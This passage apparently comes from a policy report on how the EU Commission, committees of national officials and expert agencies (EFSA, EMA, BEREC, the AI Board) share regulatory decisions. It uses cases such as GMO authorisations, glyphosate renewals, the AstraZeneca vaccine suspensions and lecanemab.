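The researchers read this as broad support for the control account, which predicts this pattern. But the advisory percentages are too low by an unknown amount. The index needs weighted votes, so the study left out contested advisory votes for which the register gave only the number of countries on each side, while keeping the unanimous ones. This problem doesn't affect the gap between the two stricter procedures.

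Neither test measures whether arguments change people's minds, which is what Joerges and Neyer cared about most. The register records a vote in favour whether a delegate was initially opposed and then persuaded or never had any doubts. Meeting frequency is a crude proxy for the quality of discussion. The published votes do not name countries, so outsiders can't check whether delegates ever vote against the interests of their own industry, whether the same few governments always object, or whether a country's vote follows the view of its own scientific agency.

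The Commission has refused requests to disclose the positions of individual countries. In June 2023, the General Court ruled on one such refusal and held that committee votes form part of deliberations and preliminary consultations within the Commission (European Commission, 2024). EU law allows some secrecy for these.

For now, the control account better explains where conflict occurs, but there is little evidence about what happens inside the meetings. Bargaining and technical debate may well coexist there. Siderius and Brandsma, whom Fernández-Pasarín and colleagues cite, found a combination of the two.

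### Genetically modified crops: the Commission decides alone

A company needs authorisation to sell a genetically modified crop as food or animal feed in the EU. As with a weedkiller, EFSA gives an opinion, the Commission drafts a decision and a committee votes, in this case the one on genetically modified food and feed.

In 2024 the Commission proposed to renew the authorisation of food and feed from MON 810, an insect-resistant maize. The committee voted on 26 April and gave no opinion. Because the draft concerned health, the Commission could not yet adopt it and went to the appeal committee. On 29 May that committee gave no opinion either, and on 2 July the Commission adopted the decision on its own.

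The other nine GMO decisions adopted that year followed the same pattern, though the first committee had voted on three of them in autumn 2023. Robert, drawing on the legal scholar Maria Weimer, had already reported in 2019 that the committee had never reached a qualified majority for or against a GMO authorisation. Each time, the Commission followed EFSA's opinion, though the law did not require it to. In 2015 and 2016 the Commission had to decide alone on 17 authorisations, 16 of them for GMOs and one for the weedkiller glyphosate.

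The European Parliament has repeatedly objected to GMO authorisations, without effect. It passed more than 36 resolutions against them between December 2015 and March 2019. On 26 November 2024 it objected to seven of that year's ten decisions, all of which the Commission had already adopted. Parliament can say that an implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers, but it can't veto the act.

EFSA's opinions match the outcome almost perfectly here, although it has little authority with the governments that vote against or abstain. The voting rules give its advice this weight because a deadlock leaves the decision to the Commission. The Commission has good reasons to follow EFSA, since it must explain any departure from the agency's opinion and a disappointed applicant can sue.

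EFSA's influence in these cases is harder to judge, because the Commission may have wanted to authorise modified crops anyway, perhaps to avoid trade disputes. A run of approvals based on favourable opinions therefore can't show whether EFSA influenced the Commission. A useful test would be an unfavourable opinion on a crop that the Commission wanted to approve.

### Does the word "technical" keep decisions away from voters?

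Robert, a political scientist at Sciences Po Lyon, wrote the 2019 report for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. Its main argument is that when officials call a decision technical, it escapes democratic debate but remains just as political. The label determines who is qualified to decide. Specialists can settle a question called technical in a closed meeting, and elected politicians seem unnecessary or even out of place.

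EU law reserves "essential" political choices for legislators and leaves the rest to the Commission. Robert points out that there is no objective way to draw this line, so the institutions bargain over it. Sometimes legislators hand over the most divisive questions because they can't agree on them. One of Robert's interviewees said that on such subjects negotiators "prefer to evade the issue than block the law".

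Robert's examples include car exhausts. In 2015, a committee of national officials let manufacturers exceed the EU's limit on nitrogen oxides by 110% for a few years and by 50% after that. The official reason was that a new road test was more demanding than the old laboratory one. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the margins went beyond measurement uncertainty and that the extra leniency, which member states and carmakers had asked for, came "without technical justification".

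The Commission also had to define endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, so that products containing them could come off the market. Its draft definition left out pesticides that work by disrupting the hormones of the pests they target. Parliament vetoed the draft in October 2017, as the procedure for pesticides allowed.

Robert also thinks that the label harms the experts. EFSA can estimate whether a maize variety is safe to eat, but not which of two farming models Europe should prefer. When the Commission justifies an authorisation by EFSA's opinion alone, opponents of industrial farming have nobody else to argue with, so they attack the science, and trust in the agency suffers. Jasanoff would probably recognise the problem, since the scientists have to answer for a choice that others attributed to them.

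Most of the published replies come from people with a stake in the outcome. The European Seed Association defended the existing procedure, and the lobbyist Daniel Guéguen warned that letting public opinion overrule the agencies would take Europe "back to the era of kerosene lamps".

Elected legislators debated modified food when they wrote the law on it, and they decided what an applicant has to prove. A company that meets those conditions can reasonably expect the same answer as the last company that met them. If Parliament voted on each maize variety, a temporary majority could change the rules for one applicant without changing the law. National governments still vote on these authorisations, even though they are called "technical". They could reject any of them with a qualified majority, but they have never formed one.

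That reply works less well for questions that the legislators left open on purpose. Even the law on modified food allows the Commission to consider "other legitimate factors" besides safety, so the Commission does have a choice to make, and following EFSA every time is one way of making it. Robert's criticism is convincing for cases like these. As a description of comitology in general it goes too far, because Robert picked cases that had caused a row, and in more than three-quarters of the votes from 2008 to 2013 no government objected at all. (Robert would answer that officials can also make political choices by agreement, which is true but hard to measure.)

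### The 2017 reform proposal

The Commission disliked being blamed for these decisions. In February 2017 it proposed amending Regulation 182/2011 so that the appeal committee would count only votes for and against, which would prevent governments from causing a deadlock by abstaining. The proposal would also have made each country's vote in the appeal committee public, allowed a second appeal meeting with ministers present, and let the Commission ask the Council for a non-binding opinion.

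The new way of counting, which leaves out abstentions and absences, would not have ended every deadlock. In the 2009 vote, with 167 for and 109 against, supporters would have had 60.5% of the votes. A qualified majority then required about 74%, so the result would still have been no opinion. The change would have helped only where a large majority of the votes cast for or against were on the same side.

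Publishing the votes might have mattered more. A minister who had abstained on a weedkiller would have had to explain the abstention at home, and researchers could have started to test whether countries follow their own scientists. Robert welcomed the idea as a first step but expected lobbyists to use the information more than ordinary citizens, who rarely look at the register.

The European Commission's 2017 proposal to change the rules had stalled by May 2019. According to the Commission's October 2025 description of the procedure, it could still adopt an act if the appeal committee gave no opinion. All ten GMO authorisations of 2024 went through under the existing rules.

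## Why is EMA's advice usually followed while EFSA's is often disputed?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) formally have much the same role, but in 2024 national officials approved every draft on human medicines and none on genetically modified food.

That comparison exaggerates the gap. The committee for novel food and toxicological safety also approved every draft that year, and EFSA does much of the science in that field. Most of EFSA's work is as uncontroversial as most of EMA's. But EFSA has had long public disputes over a weedkiller, several insecticides and a chemical in food packaging, and EMA has had far fewer.

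### How each agency produces an opinion

A company that wants an EU-wide licence for a new medicine applies directly to EMA. The agency's human medicines committee (CHMP) has one member and one alternate from each EU country, plus Iceland and Norway. National governments appoint them, mostly from the staff of national medicines agencies, and the committee can add up to five specialists.

One committee member becomes the rapporteur for the application and another the co-rapporteur. Each prepares a separate assessment with a team that may include experts from several countries. The committee then tries to agree, and votes only if it can't. A second committee, the PRAC, monitors side effects once a medicine is in use. Every government appoints a member to it as well, and the Commission adds experts and representatives of doctors and patients.

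EFSA has ten scientific panels of up to 21 members each. Its management board selects independent scientists for the panels through an open call, and no country has a reserved seat. A working group of panel members and outside specialists drafts each opinion, often with a public consultation, and the panel adopts it by majority. A 2019 reform gave every member state a representative on the management board and asked governments to help find candidates, but it didn't give them seats on the panels.

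| | EMA's human medicines committee | EFSA's scientific panels |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One per country, mostly regulators | Independent scientists, mostly academics |
| Who appoints them | National governments | EFSA's management board |
| Who drafts | Two rapporteurs with national agency staff | A working group |
| How they decide | Consensus if possible, otherwise a vote | Majority |
| What they assess | Benefits against risks | Risks |

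Pesticides don't go through these panels in the same way. A national authority drafts the assessment and experts from other countries review it, so national regulators do take part in EFSA's most disputed area of work apart from modified crops.

The Commission's 2023 proposal to reform pharmaceutical law would simplify EMA's structure. The CHMP and the PRAC would remain the main committees for human medicines, while working parties would replace the separate committees on rare diseases, children's medicines and advanced therapies. The CHMP would gain members who represent patients and health professionals but keep one national member per country, so it would not become a panel like EFSA's. Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on the reform package in December 2025.

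### How often the Commission follows each agency

Gehring and Krapohl (2007), in *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control*, studied the early years of EU-wide medicines licensing, which began in 1995. They used official figures, their own count of published opinions, and interviews at EMA and the German medicines agency. No Commission proposal up to May 2001 departed from the EMA committee's opinion, and Gehring and Krapohl knew of no later departure. Of 262 decisions, national officials adopted 253 in writing, without a meeting. The officials supported four of the other nine unanimously and five by a qualified majority, and rejected none.

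An agency's opinions can match every final decision without having influenced any of them, as the invented example of 100 opinions showed. EMA probably did influence the Commission, because the Commission had no scientific staff of its own to check EMA's work and is unlikely to have held a view on most drugs before receiving EMA's opinion. The Commission might have approved many drugs by default, though, so EMA's influence was probably greatest when it advised refusal or attached conditions.

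In at least one later case, the Commission did not follow EMA's advice. It refused to authorise Orphacol, a drug EMA had recommended, although national officials had voted against the refusal, and the EU's General Court annulled the refusal in 2013. Companies that expect a negative opinion can also withdraw their applications, which keeps some likely disputes out of any count.

No comparable figure seems to exist for all of EFSA's work, and one would be hard to produce. EMA recommends granting or refusing a licence, so anyone can see whether the Commission agreed. EFSA's conclusion on a pesticide lists risks and missing data, and the Commission decides whether they justify a ban.

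The Commission has followed EFSA's favourable opinions on modified crops even without the support of a majority of governments. In other cases it has approved substances despite EFSA's warnings. For example, it renewed the approval of the insecticide cypermethrin, for which EFSA had identified "critical areas of concern", because it said farmers could reduce the harm to wildlife. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in December 2025. According to *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*, a statement by PAN Europe, the campaign group that brought the case, the Commission must explain in detail why it renews a substance despite such concerns, and can't rely on protective measures that nobody has shown to be realistic.

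The two agencies therefore differ less in how the Commission treats them than in how governments and the public do.

### National regulators inside the committee

Gehring and Krapohl attribute much of EMA's strength to the national regulators on its committee. An average application ran to about 250,000 pages, more than a professor with another job could read, but the rapporteurs could give it to staff at their own agencies. By the time the opinion reached the governments, their national experts had helped write it or at least examined it.

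An outvoted member can also warn the government at home, which can then raise objections in the standing committee. Gehring and Krapohl compare this to a fire alarm. It is rarely used, but the possibility encourages the scientific committee to write opinions that can withstand objections. Of 242 opinions published between 1995 and the end of 2002, the scientific committee adopted only 23 by majority vote.

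The European Parliament had wanted a committee of independent scientists instead. Gehring and Krapohl think this would have weakened EMA. The scientists would have had to rely either on their own institutes, some of which take money from drug companies, or on a much larger central staff, which governments would probably have wanted to supervise more closely.

The history of medicines licensing gives this argument some support. Before 1995, governments regularly refused to recognise each other's licences, and the attempt to build a common market by recognising them failed. Medicines were just as useful then, and the public was probably no more interested in licensing, so neither factor can explain the improvement after 1995. But the new system also took away each country's power to keep a medicine out on its own, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from bringing the regulators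 together.

*Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority* (Chatzopoulou, Leiva Eriksson and Eriksson, 2020) applies the same reasoning to food. It compares the two agencies' rules and structures, and counts each country's appointments to EFSA's panel on genetically modified organisms. From 2003 through the panel whose term ended in 2021, eight countries had 72% of the 117 appointments. Five of the countries with many seats (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom) strongly tended to vote for authorisation between 2003 and 2015. Croatia, Cyprus, Lithuania and Luxembourg, which tended to vote against, had never had a member on the panel.

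Chatzopoulou and colleagues conclude that giving every country a seat on the panel would help the panel's reasoning reach national ministries and help settle scientific disagreements before the vote. But the causation may run the other way, since a country whose voters dislike genetically modified crops probably trains fewer specialists in them and puts forward fewer candidates. France and Italy also tended to abstain despite having plenty of seats. Chatzopoulou and colleagues also wrongly state that medicines have no comitology procedure, which makes the contrast between the agencies look sharper than it is.

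Pesticides are a bigger problem for their argument, since national experts take part in those assessments and ministers still fight over the results.

### Who benefits, and what the law allows

Genetic modification is routine in drug manufacturing and meets much less opposition there than in food. Chatzopoulou and colleagues cite research in which people accepted the technology more readily for medical purposes. Because the technique is similar in both uses, this is useful evidence that purpose affects acceptance.

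A patient who risks a drug's side effects may also benefit from the drug. Someone who eats bread with traces of a weedkiller gains at most a slightly lower price, while most of the benefit goes to the farmer and the manufacturer. EMA weighs benefits against risks, so its opinion covers most of what a government needs to know before granting a licence. EFSA assesses only the risk, so the argument about whether a pesticide is worth having starts after EFSA has finished, and people who lose that argument often blame EFSA.

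The law reinforces the difference. Medicines law requires licensing decisions to be based on quality, safety and efficacy, with narrow exceptions such as moral objections to abortion drugs. Governments can't refuse a licence to protect a local manufacturer or save money. Food law lets the Commission consider other legitimate factors, as the dispute over genetically modified crops showed, so a government that objects to industrial farming has at least some legal basis for raising that objection.

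Companies can enforce the medicines rules in court. In 2000 the Commission withdrew the licences of several old slimming drugs after EMA's committee changed its mind about them. The manufacturers sued, and in 2002 the EU's lower court ruled in their favour because the committee had no new scientific evidence and had only reassessed the old evidence. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling the next year. Gehring and Krapohl think such rules constrain politicians even more than they constrain scientists, because scientists are better at arguing about safety and efficacy.

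EMA's committee has also limited its own discretion. By June 2003 it had 146 guidelines in force on how it judges particular kinds of evidence. Companies could therefore predict much of what the committee would want, and a government that disliked an opinion would have found it harder to call the opinion arbitrary.

All this could make a government respect EMA's opinions even if it had nobody on the committee. The effects of the law and of national membership are hard to separate because both arrived with the 1995 system.

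### How agencies protect their reputations

Agencies may also adapt their advice to the audiences they fear most. According to reputation theory, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed from the history of American agencies, regulators try to protect a reputation for doing something no other body can. For a risk assessor, this can be a reputation for the best science or for the most careful protection of public health, and sometimes an agency can't easily maintain both.

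*Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (Rimkutė, 2018) tested the idea on bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics and can linings. In 2011 the French agency ANSES warned that the chemical might harm unborn children. In 2015 EFSA concluded that it posed no health risk to consumers at current levels of exposure. The two agencies had similar resources and largely the same evidence.

ANSES faced campaigners, a health ministry and a parliament that all wanted action, so it mainly feared seeming careless about public health. It focused more on whether the chemical could cause harm than on how likely that harm was. EFSA faced opponents who disagreed with one another. Manufacturers and several governments rejected the French position, while campaigners accused EFSA of being close to industry. EFSA spent almost three years on an assessment that weighed each study's quality and quantified the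 uncertainties. Rimkutė reads this as an attempt to prevail through better science.

The study used documents, 13 interviews (three with agency staff) and observation of a public meeting. Rimkutė acknowledges that it did not test other explanations, such as how well each agency's rules protected it from politicians. In 2023, after the study, EFSA reduced its safe daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, citing effects on the immune system, and EMA formally disagreed with the method. The Commission sided with EFSA and banned the chemical in most food packaging in 2024. Either the pressures on EFSA had changed or the evidence had, and researchers can't use a theory of reputation to tell which without measuring the evidence separately.

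An earlier study comes closer to accusing EFSA of distorting its science. In April 2012 the Commission asked EFSA to assess whether neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides, endangered bees. It told EFSA to take account of guidance that EFSA was still writing. This guidance set a higher standard for field trials, and most of the trials that manufacturers had already run did not meet it. Laboratory studies, which tended to find harm, therefore carried more weight. EFSA reported high risks in January 2013, six months before it finalised the guidance.

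Fifteen member states voted for restrictions, eight voted against and four abstained. The Commission imposed the restrictions anyway, citing EFSA. The United States and Canada kept the products on the market, although they had access to many of the same studies.

*Explaining Differences in Scientific Expertise Use* (Rimkutė, 2015) traces this decision through documents and ten interviews. It concludes that the Commission was under heavy pressure from campaigners and beekeepers, and that EFSA used evidence to substantiate what the Commission already wanted. If so, the Commission was following advice it had helped to shape.

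The evidence for this is suggestive but one-sided. Five of the interviewees came from industry and five from universities, and none spoke for the Commission or EFSA. Manufacturers had an obvious reason to describe the new standard as a trick. The standard may have been better science, since a field trial too small to detect dead bees can't show that a product is safe. EFSA confirmed the risks when it reviewed the three substances again in 2018, and the EU banned outdoor use, but EFSA used the disputed guidance for that review too.

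None of this directly explains why EMA's advice is disputed less often. *Strategic silence or regulatory talk?* (Rimkutė, 2020) uses documents and interviews with senior officials to compare EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), but not EMA, with the US Environmental Protection Agency. During the controversy over the weedkiller glyphosate, the two European agencies answered their critics at length, while the American agency, which had a longer-established reputation, often stayed silent. The theory explains how agencies write and defend their advice more convincingly than it explains why governments accept it, and a strong reputation may partly result from having had few public disputes.

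### Glyphosate, from 2015 to 2026

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup and the world's most widely used weedkiller. Its EU approval was due for renewal when the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in March 2015. That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

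IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, without estimating how likely that is at the doses people encounter. For glyphosate, it relied on published studies, including studies of the mixtures that farmers spray. EFSA assessed glyphosate by itself and also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted. These differences explain part of the conflict, but the scientists also disagreed about how to interpret the same mouse tumour data.

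Germany's authority had drafted the EU assessment, and experts from all but one participating country agreed with EFSA's conclusion about cancer. ECHA reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The votes were still difficult, which suggests that national participation is not enough to prevent disputes.

| Vote | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016, appeal committee | Short extension while ECHA finished its work | No opinion; the Commission extended |
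| 9 November 2017, standing committee | Renewal for five years | 14 for, 9 against, 5 abstaining; no opinion |
| 27 November 2017, appeal committee | Renewal for five years | 18 for, 9 against, 1 abstaining; positive opinion |
| November 2022, appeal committee | Extension for one year | No opinion; the Commission extended |
| October and November 2023, both committees | Renewal for ten years | No opinion twice; the Commission renewed |

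The Commission's first draft, in early 2016, would have renewed glyphosate's approval for 15 years. By the end of 2017 the Commission had cut this to five years, although EFSA's view on whether glyphosate causes cancer had not changed. The renewal passed only because Germany switched from abstaining to voting in favour. The agriculture minister cast that vote against the environment minister's wishes, which caused a political row in Germany. Meanwhile, a million people had signed a European citizens' initiative for a ban. The Commission responded with the 2019 reform of EFSA, which requires the agency to publish the studies that companies submit.

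The second round was similar. EFSA had not finished its new assessment when the approval ran out in December 2022, so the Commission extended it for a year. In July 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern but listed several data gaps. France and Germany abstained that autumn, the committees deadlocked, and the Commission renewed the approval until December 2033.

Environmental groups then went to court. In *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025), a German foundation that campaigns for bees challenged the one-year extension in the EU General Court. Bayer, which makes Roundup, argued that the later renewal had made the case pointless. The court disagreed and ruled for the foundation on 19 November. According to the foundation, the ruling means that the Commission may not extend approvals automatically when an assessment is late and must check whether the manufacturers caused the delay.

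The Commission did not reopen the decision. According to Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026), the Commission told the foundation in July 2026 that the ten-year renewal had made a review unnecessary, and the foundation sued again in September, this time for failure to act. The renewal is also being challenged. The court heard one of the cases in April 2026 and had not ruled by 30 October, according to *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026), a statement by Agir pour l'Environnement, one of the claimants.

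The 2025 ruling concerned the Commission's conduct while EFSA was still working, so it isn't a judgment on EFSA's science. The claimants in the later cases do challenge the science.

Political attention explains the glyphosate dispute better than the make-up of EFSA's expert groups does. The EU first approved glyphosate in 2002 with little public argument, and the dispute began when IARC's classification made headlines. The classification also gave opponents a respected scientific body to cite, so ministers could vote against EFSA without appearing to reject science. EMA seldom faces a rival of that standing within Europe.

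### The AstraZeneca vaccine, March 2021

EMA recommended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine for adults of all ages on 29 January 2021, and the Commission authorised it the same day. Several countries immediately restricted it to younger adults because the trials had included few older people.

In early March, Austria stopped using one batch after a vaccinated nurse died of a blood-clotting disorder. Denmark suspended the vaccine altogether on 11 March, and Norway and Iceland followed. EMA responded that nothing so far indicated that the vaccine had caused the clots, and that countries could keep using it during the investigation. On 15 March, Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspended the vaccine anyway.

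The PRAC reported on 18 March. About 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and the committee had examined 25 cases of two rare clotting conditions, nine of them fatal. It concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, but that a link to these conditions was possible. Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine within days.

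But they didn't return to the original advice. France limited the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, and Germany soon set its own limit at 60. On 7 April EMA said the clots should appear on the label as a very rare side effect, but it did not recommend an age limit. A week later Denmark dropped the vaccine for good.

All of these EU countries had members on both EMA committees. Germany's suspension even followed a recommendation from the Paul Ehrlich Institute, the national vaccines regulator, which takes part in EMA's work. Membership didn't stop national regulators from diverging from EMA when a mistake might have cost lives within days and in full public view. Reputation theory fits the suspensions fairly well, since an agency that ignores a warning about a fatal side effect can expect more blame than one that pauses for a few days. It is harder to show that fear of blame, rather than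 ordinary caution, drove the decision.

The later age limits are weaker evidence of a dispute with EMA, because the agency had assessed whether the vaccine did more good than harm overall. A health ministry also had to decide whether to give it to a healthy 30-year-old when infections were low and another vaccine would soon be available. Denmark could accept every figure in EMA's report and still prefer to wait for a different product. Later in April, EMA itself published an analysis showing that the balance of benefits and harms varied with age and infection levels.

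So EMA's advice seems to have had considerable influence on the decision to restart use of the vaccine, and much less on who then got it. Measuring how often Commission decisions follow EMA's advice would miss much of this disagreement, because the authorisation remained valid throughout and the advice would count as followed.

### Lecanemab, 2024–2025

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that removes the protein amyloid from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease. It slows their decline slightly but can cause brain swelling and bleeding. EMA's committee recommended refusing it in July 2024, after the United States, Japan and several other countries had approved it. The committee thought the effect was too small to justify the risk, according to Citeline's *EU Blow For Alzheimer’s Drug Leqembi; Eisai To Appeal*.

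Eisai, the manufacturer, asked for a re-examination. On 14 November the committee reversed itself by majority vote and recommended the drug for a smaller group, which excluded patients with two copies of the gene variant ApoE4 because they have the highest risk of brain swelling and bleeding. In the remaining patients, symptoms worsened over 18 months by 1.22 points with the drug and 1.75 points with a placebo, on an 18-point scale. About 9% of those given the drug had brain swelling, compared with nearly 13% in the wider group.

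Normally the Commission would have approved the drug within a couple of months. Instead it asked the committee whether safety information that had emerged since November changed the opinion, and whether the instructions for reducing the risk were clear enough. The committee replied that the opinion needed no update, according to EMA (2025). In a letter to the health commissioner, Alzheimer Europe (2025), a federation of patients' associations, noted that the committee had reached this second conclusion by consensus.

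National officials still couldn't agree. The standing committee gave no opinion on 21 March 2025, and neither did the appeal committee on 7 April. The Commission approved the drug on its own on 15 April. Alzheimer Europe reported that fewer than ten medicines out of more than 3,500 procedures had ever gone to the appeal committee.

The deadlock over lecanemab is more likely to have come from the drug's small benefit than from a lack of national representation or public hostility. Countries had members on the committee that recommended it, and campaigners were pressing for approval rather than a ban. Governments could see the risk of brain bleeding clearly, but specialists disagreed about whether patients would even notice a difference of half a point. In this respect, lecanemab was more like a pesticide than a typical new medicine.

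The split inside the CHMP probably also contributed. Gehring and Krapohl expected that an outvoted member might alert their government at home, and some members were outvoted in November. The February consensus doesn't rule this out, because members who had opposed the drug could accept that the new safety data changed nothing and still think the original decision was wrong. The register doesn't show how each country voted, so outsiders can't check whether the governments that withheld support were those whose experts had been outvoted.

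The Commission resolved the deadlock by following the agency, as it does for modified maize. Governments that disliked the result could still decline to pay for the drug, because an EU licence leaves decisions on price and reimbursement to each member state, as EMA had pointed out when it recommended lecanemab.

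## How do national authorities take up or resist central expertise?

National authorities are responsible for applying EU rules and opinions, and they can do so promptly, loosely or hardly at all. Much of the guidance from EU bodies isn't binding. The regulatory network that connects the national authorities therefore has a large influence on whether an expert's conclusion changes what an inspector does.

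### How networks spread common practice

National regulators in European networks agree informally on a common practice and introduce it at home, without anyone having to give the EU new powers. Maggetti and Gilardi (2011), in *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, report that the political scientists Burkard Eberlein and Edgar Grande thought peer pressure and concern for reputation could improve regulators' work. But informal agreement is fragile when one country's gain is another's loss, and voters can't easily hold anybody responsible for it.

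National authorities usually take up central expertise through joint guidelines. Staff from several national regulators draft the guidelines in a working group, and a board of the heads of all the regulators adopts them. The staff also learn new methods and meet colleagues abroad whom they can consult later. Some networks lend out specialists as well. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, runs a Support Pool of Experts to give them common tools and access to outside expertise, according to a description reprinted by the certification scheme Europrivacy.

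Peer review, in which regulators check how closely a colleague's practice matches the guidelines, seems to work better when the results are public. *Network governance and the domestic adoption of soft rules* (2014), a comparison of four European networks, finds that monitoring and public reporting raised the final level of adoption. Countries adopted guidance earlier in fields where their policies depended heavily on one another. A regulator may legally ignore such guidance, but it will have to explain its decision to its colleagues, and companies that operate in several countries will ask why it is the exception.

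### Securities regulators and voluntary standards

Maggetti and Gilardi studied the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), a network of stock-market watchdogs that an EU agency has since replaced. They examined 29 regulators (27 member states, Norway and Iceland) from 2001 to 2010. CESR's standards were voluntary, but countries could turn them into binding national rules. The network's own review panel scored each item of a standard 1 if a country had made it binding, 0.5 if it had done so partly and 0 if it hadn't.

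By 2010 most countries had adopted at least part of the four sets of standards in the study, though Austria and Iceland had adopted only the least demanding one. How closely a country's rules already matched the standards doesn't explain much about whether it adopted them. Britain and Ireland, whose rules were already similar, adopted all four sets, but so did Greece and Cyprus, whose rules were among the least compatible.

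Maggetti and Gilardi then asked whether a regulator's position in the network mattered for one standard, on enforcing financial reporting rules. They measured each regulator's centrality by counting how often it sat on the same bodies as others. Two regulators that shared one working group for three years and another for one year had a tie of strength four.

Central regulators had adopted more of the standard by 2006, but most of the others then caught up. According to the regression, a country that had adopted none of it by 2006 would reach about 0.70 by 2010, and one at 0.5 would reach about 0.88. The gap narrowed partly because a country already at 1 can't rise any further, but the countries that started behind clearly did adopt more of the standard.

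Maggetti and Gilardi think central regulators benefited mainly from better information, because position affected the speed of adoption more than its final level. These regulators may also have adopted the standard early because they had shaped it to suit themselves. A CESR executive told the researchers that a working group with a member from every national authority had written the standard without outsiders. In this case the "central" expertise was the national regulators' own knowledge, which probably made it easier for them to accept.

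The study doesn't show whether regulators enforced the rules after adopting them. Maggetti and Gilardi also chose a network where they expected high adoption, and they describe their results as a likely upper limit for other networks. Consistent with that, *The Politics of Network Governance in Europe* (2014) reports considerable adoption among energy regulators too, but at most a small effect of centrality.

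### The telecoms board leaves room for national choices

The Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC) has had less success in making national practice uniform. The European Commission's *Evaluation of BEREC and the BEREC Office* (2026) draws on a consultants' study covering 2019 to 2023, which used 57 interviews, two surveys, five case studies and observation of three workshops.

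BEREC wrote ten sets of guidelines under the EU's telecoms code. The Commission considers them well researched, but says BEREC drafted them to leave national regulators flexibility. The rules allow BEREC to decide most matters by simple majority, yet it tries to reach consensus and accommodate national approaches. Its guidelines on co-investment, for example, list in detail what a regulator should consider when companies build a fibre network together, but not how regulators will weigh those points, which left companies unsure how to design an offer. BEREC's guidelines on mapping broadband coverage aligned countries' methods, but the results still can't be compared across borders.

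The consultants gave the guidelines 4 for completeness and 3 for effectiveness, and gave BEREC's databases 4 and 2. One reason is that BEREC's members don't always have the relevant powers in their own countries. For example, its database on access to emergency services is patchy partly because a different authority is responsible for those services in some countries.

The Commission is not neutral on BEREC, since it once proposed making it a full EU agency and the legislators refused. Also, 28 of the 38 regulators approached for the survey replied, but only about a fifth of the other organisations did. Still, some national regulators, like industry and Commission officials, criticised BEREC for texts that often reconcile national practices instead of setting a common one.

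Privacy regulators have a similar problem. According to *The European Data Protection Board*, a study of the board's role, national authorities publish their own guidelines alongside the board's, so companies face fragmented instructions. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, has suggested that better cooperation between these authorities may require a stronger board.

Flexible wording can have reasons other than resistance. Telecoms networks differ between countries, and a stricter text might have lost the support of the people who had to apply it. But if a guideline permits nearly everything that regulators already do, an outsider can learn very little about the experts' influence from full compliance.

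### Do the best-staffed regulators dominate?

Maggetti and Gilardi found little evidence that large authorities run the network, even though they can send people to every working group. Regulators with more employees were slightly more central, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Regulators from older member states were more central, as were those from newer members with large financial industries. If Bulgaria's financial sector had been as large relative to its economy as Greece's, its regulator would have been about as central as Poland's. The energy study likewise found that a regulator's resources did not explain how central it was.

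These results are weaker than they look, because with only 29 regulators, a moderate effect of staffing could easily go unnoticed. Sharing a committee is also a crude measure of power, because a delegate who writes the draft and one who never speaks count the same. In BEREC, the regulators themselves said their budgets and staff at home affect how much they can contribute.

Regulators compete for control. Esade's *Why mandatory networks are far from conflict-free* summarises interviews with network managers, Commission officials and staff of national energy and telecoms regulators. Where EU law makes membership compulsory, members struggled hardest over who would run the network, how big it would be and what it would do. The energy regulators still formed a more integrated network than the telecoms regulators because they faced more pressure from governments and large energy companies and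 needed one another's support.

This suggests how a network can strengthen expertise. A national regulator under pressure from its minister can point to a common European position, and the central experts gain an ally in each capital. *Escaping the International Governance Dilemma?* (Eberlein and Newman, 2008) likewise argues that regulatory networks and EU institutions can reinforce each other. *Network governance and multi-level delegation* (Coen and Thatcher) is more sceptical. It argues that governments and the Commission agreed to set up these networks because they gave up few powers and kept many controls, so a network has to build informal influence or wait for a new law.

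How national authorities respond to central expertise probably depends on who does the scientific work. National staff who help write the common text have reasons to defend it at home, but they can also weaken it during drafting. A separate group of scientists may produce a bolder text, but national authorities then have less reason to feel bound by it. For general-purpose AI models, the EU has mostly chosen separate scientists.

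### The AI Board and the AI Committee

Under the AI Act, the AI Board is the main network for national authorities, but it can't give them orders. Its tasks include coordinating them, sharing technical expertise and good practice, helping to harmonise their procedures, and identifying what training their staff need. It can issue opinions on guidelines, codes of practice and standards, on request or on its own initiative, and it advises the Commission on qualified alerts.

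The Act requires two standing subgroups, one where market surveillance authorities cooperate on enforcement and one where countries coordinate their supervision of the private bodies that test and certify high-risk AI systems. The Board can create more. At a meeting in March 2026, it endorsed three reports prepared in a subgroup, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). Governments also used the Board to comment on a draft code of practice for labelling AI-generated content, so national officials can influence a technical text well before it is final.

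Until now the Board's chair has come from the country holding the EU Council's six-month presidency. Cyprus chaired the March meeting and Ireland the one on 18 November 2026. At the November meeting, the Board endorsed new rules under which members will elect a chair for two years. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the rules will apply from the next meeting, expected in early March. BEREC elects its chair for only one year, though the Austrian regulator RTR notes that the incoming and outgoing chairs help to run it.

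A two-year term should give a chair time to learn the subject and follow a disputed guideline from first draft to adoption. It may also make the chair less dependent on the AI Office, which prepares the agenda. But electing the chair removes the guaranteed turn that the presidency gave small countries.

Governments can resist more forcefully in the AI Committee, but only when the Commission needs an implementing act, as it did to set up the scientific panel. The Committee doesn't review guidelines, decisions about a particular company's model or, since the Omnibus, codes of practice, so it has no say over many of the AI Office's technical judgments.

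### National authorities are still taking shape

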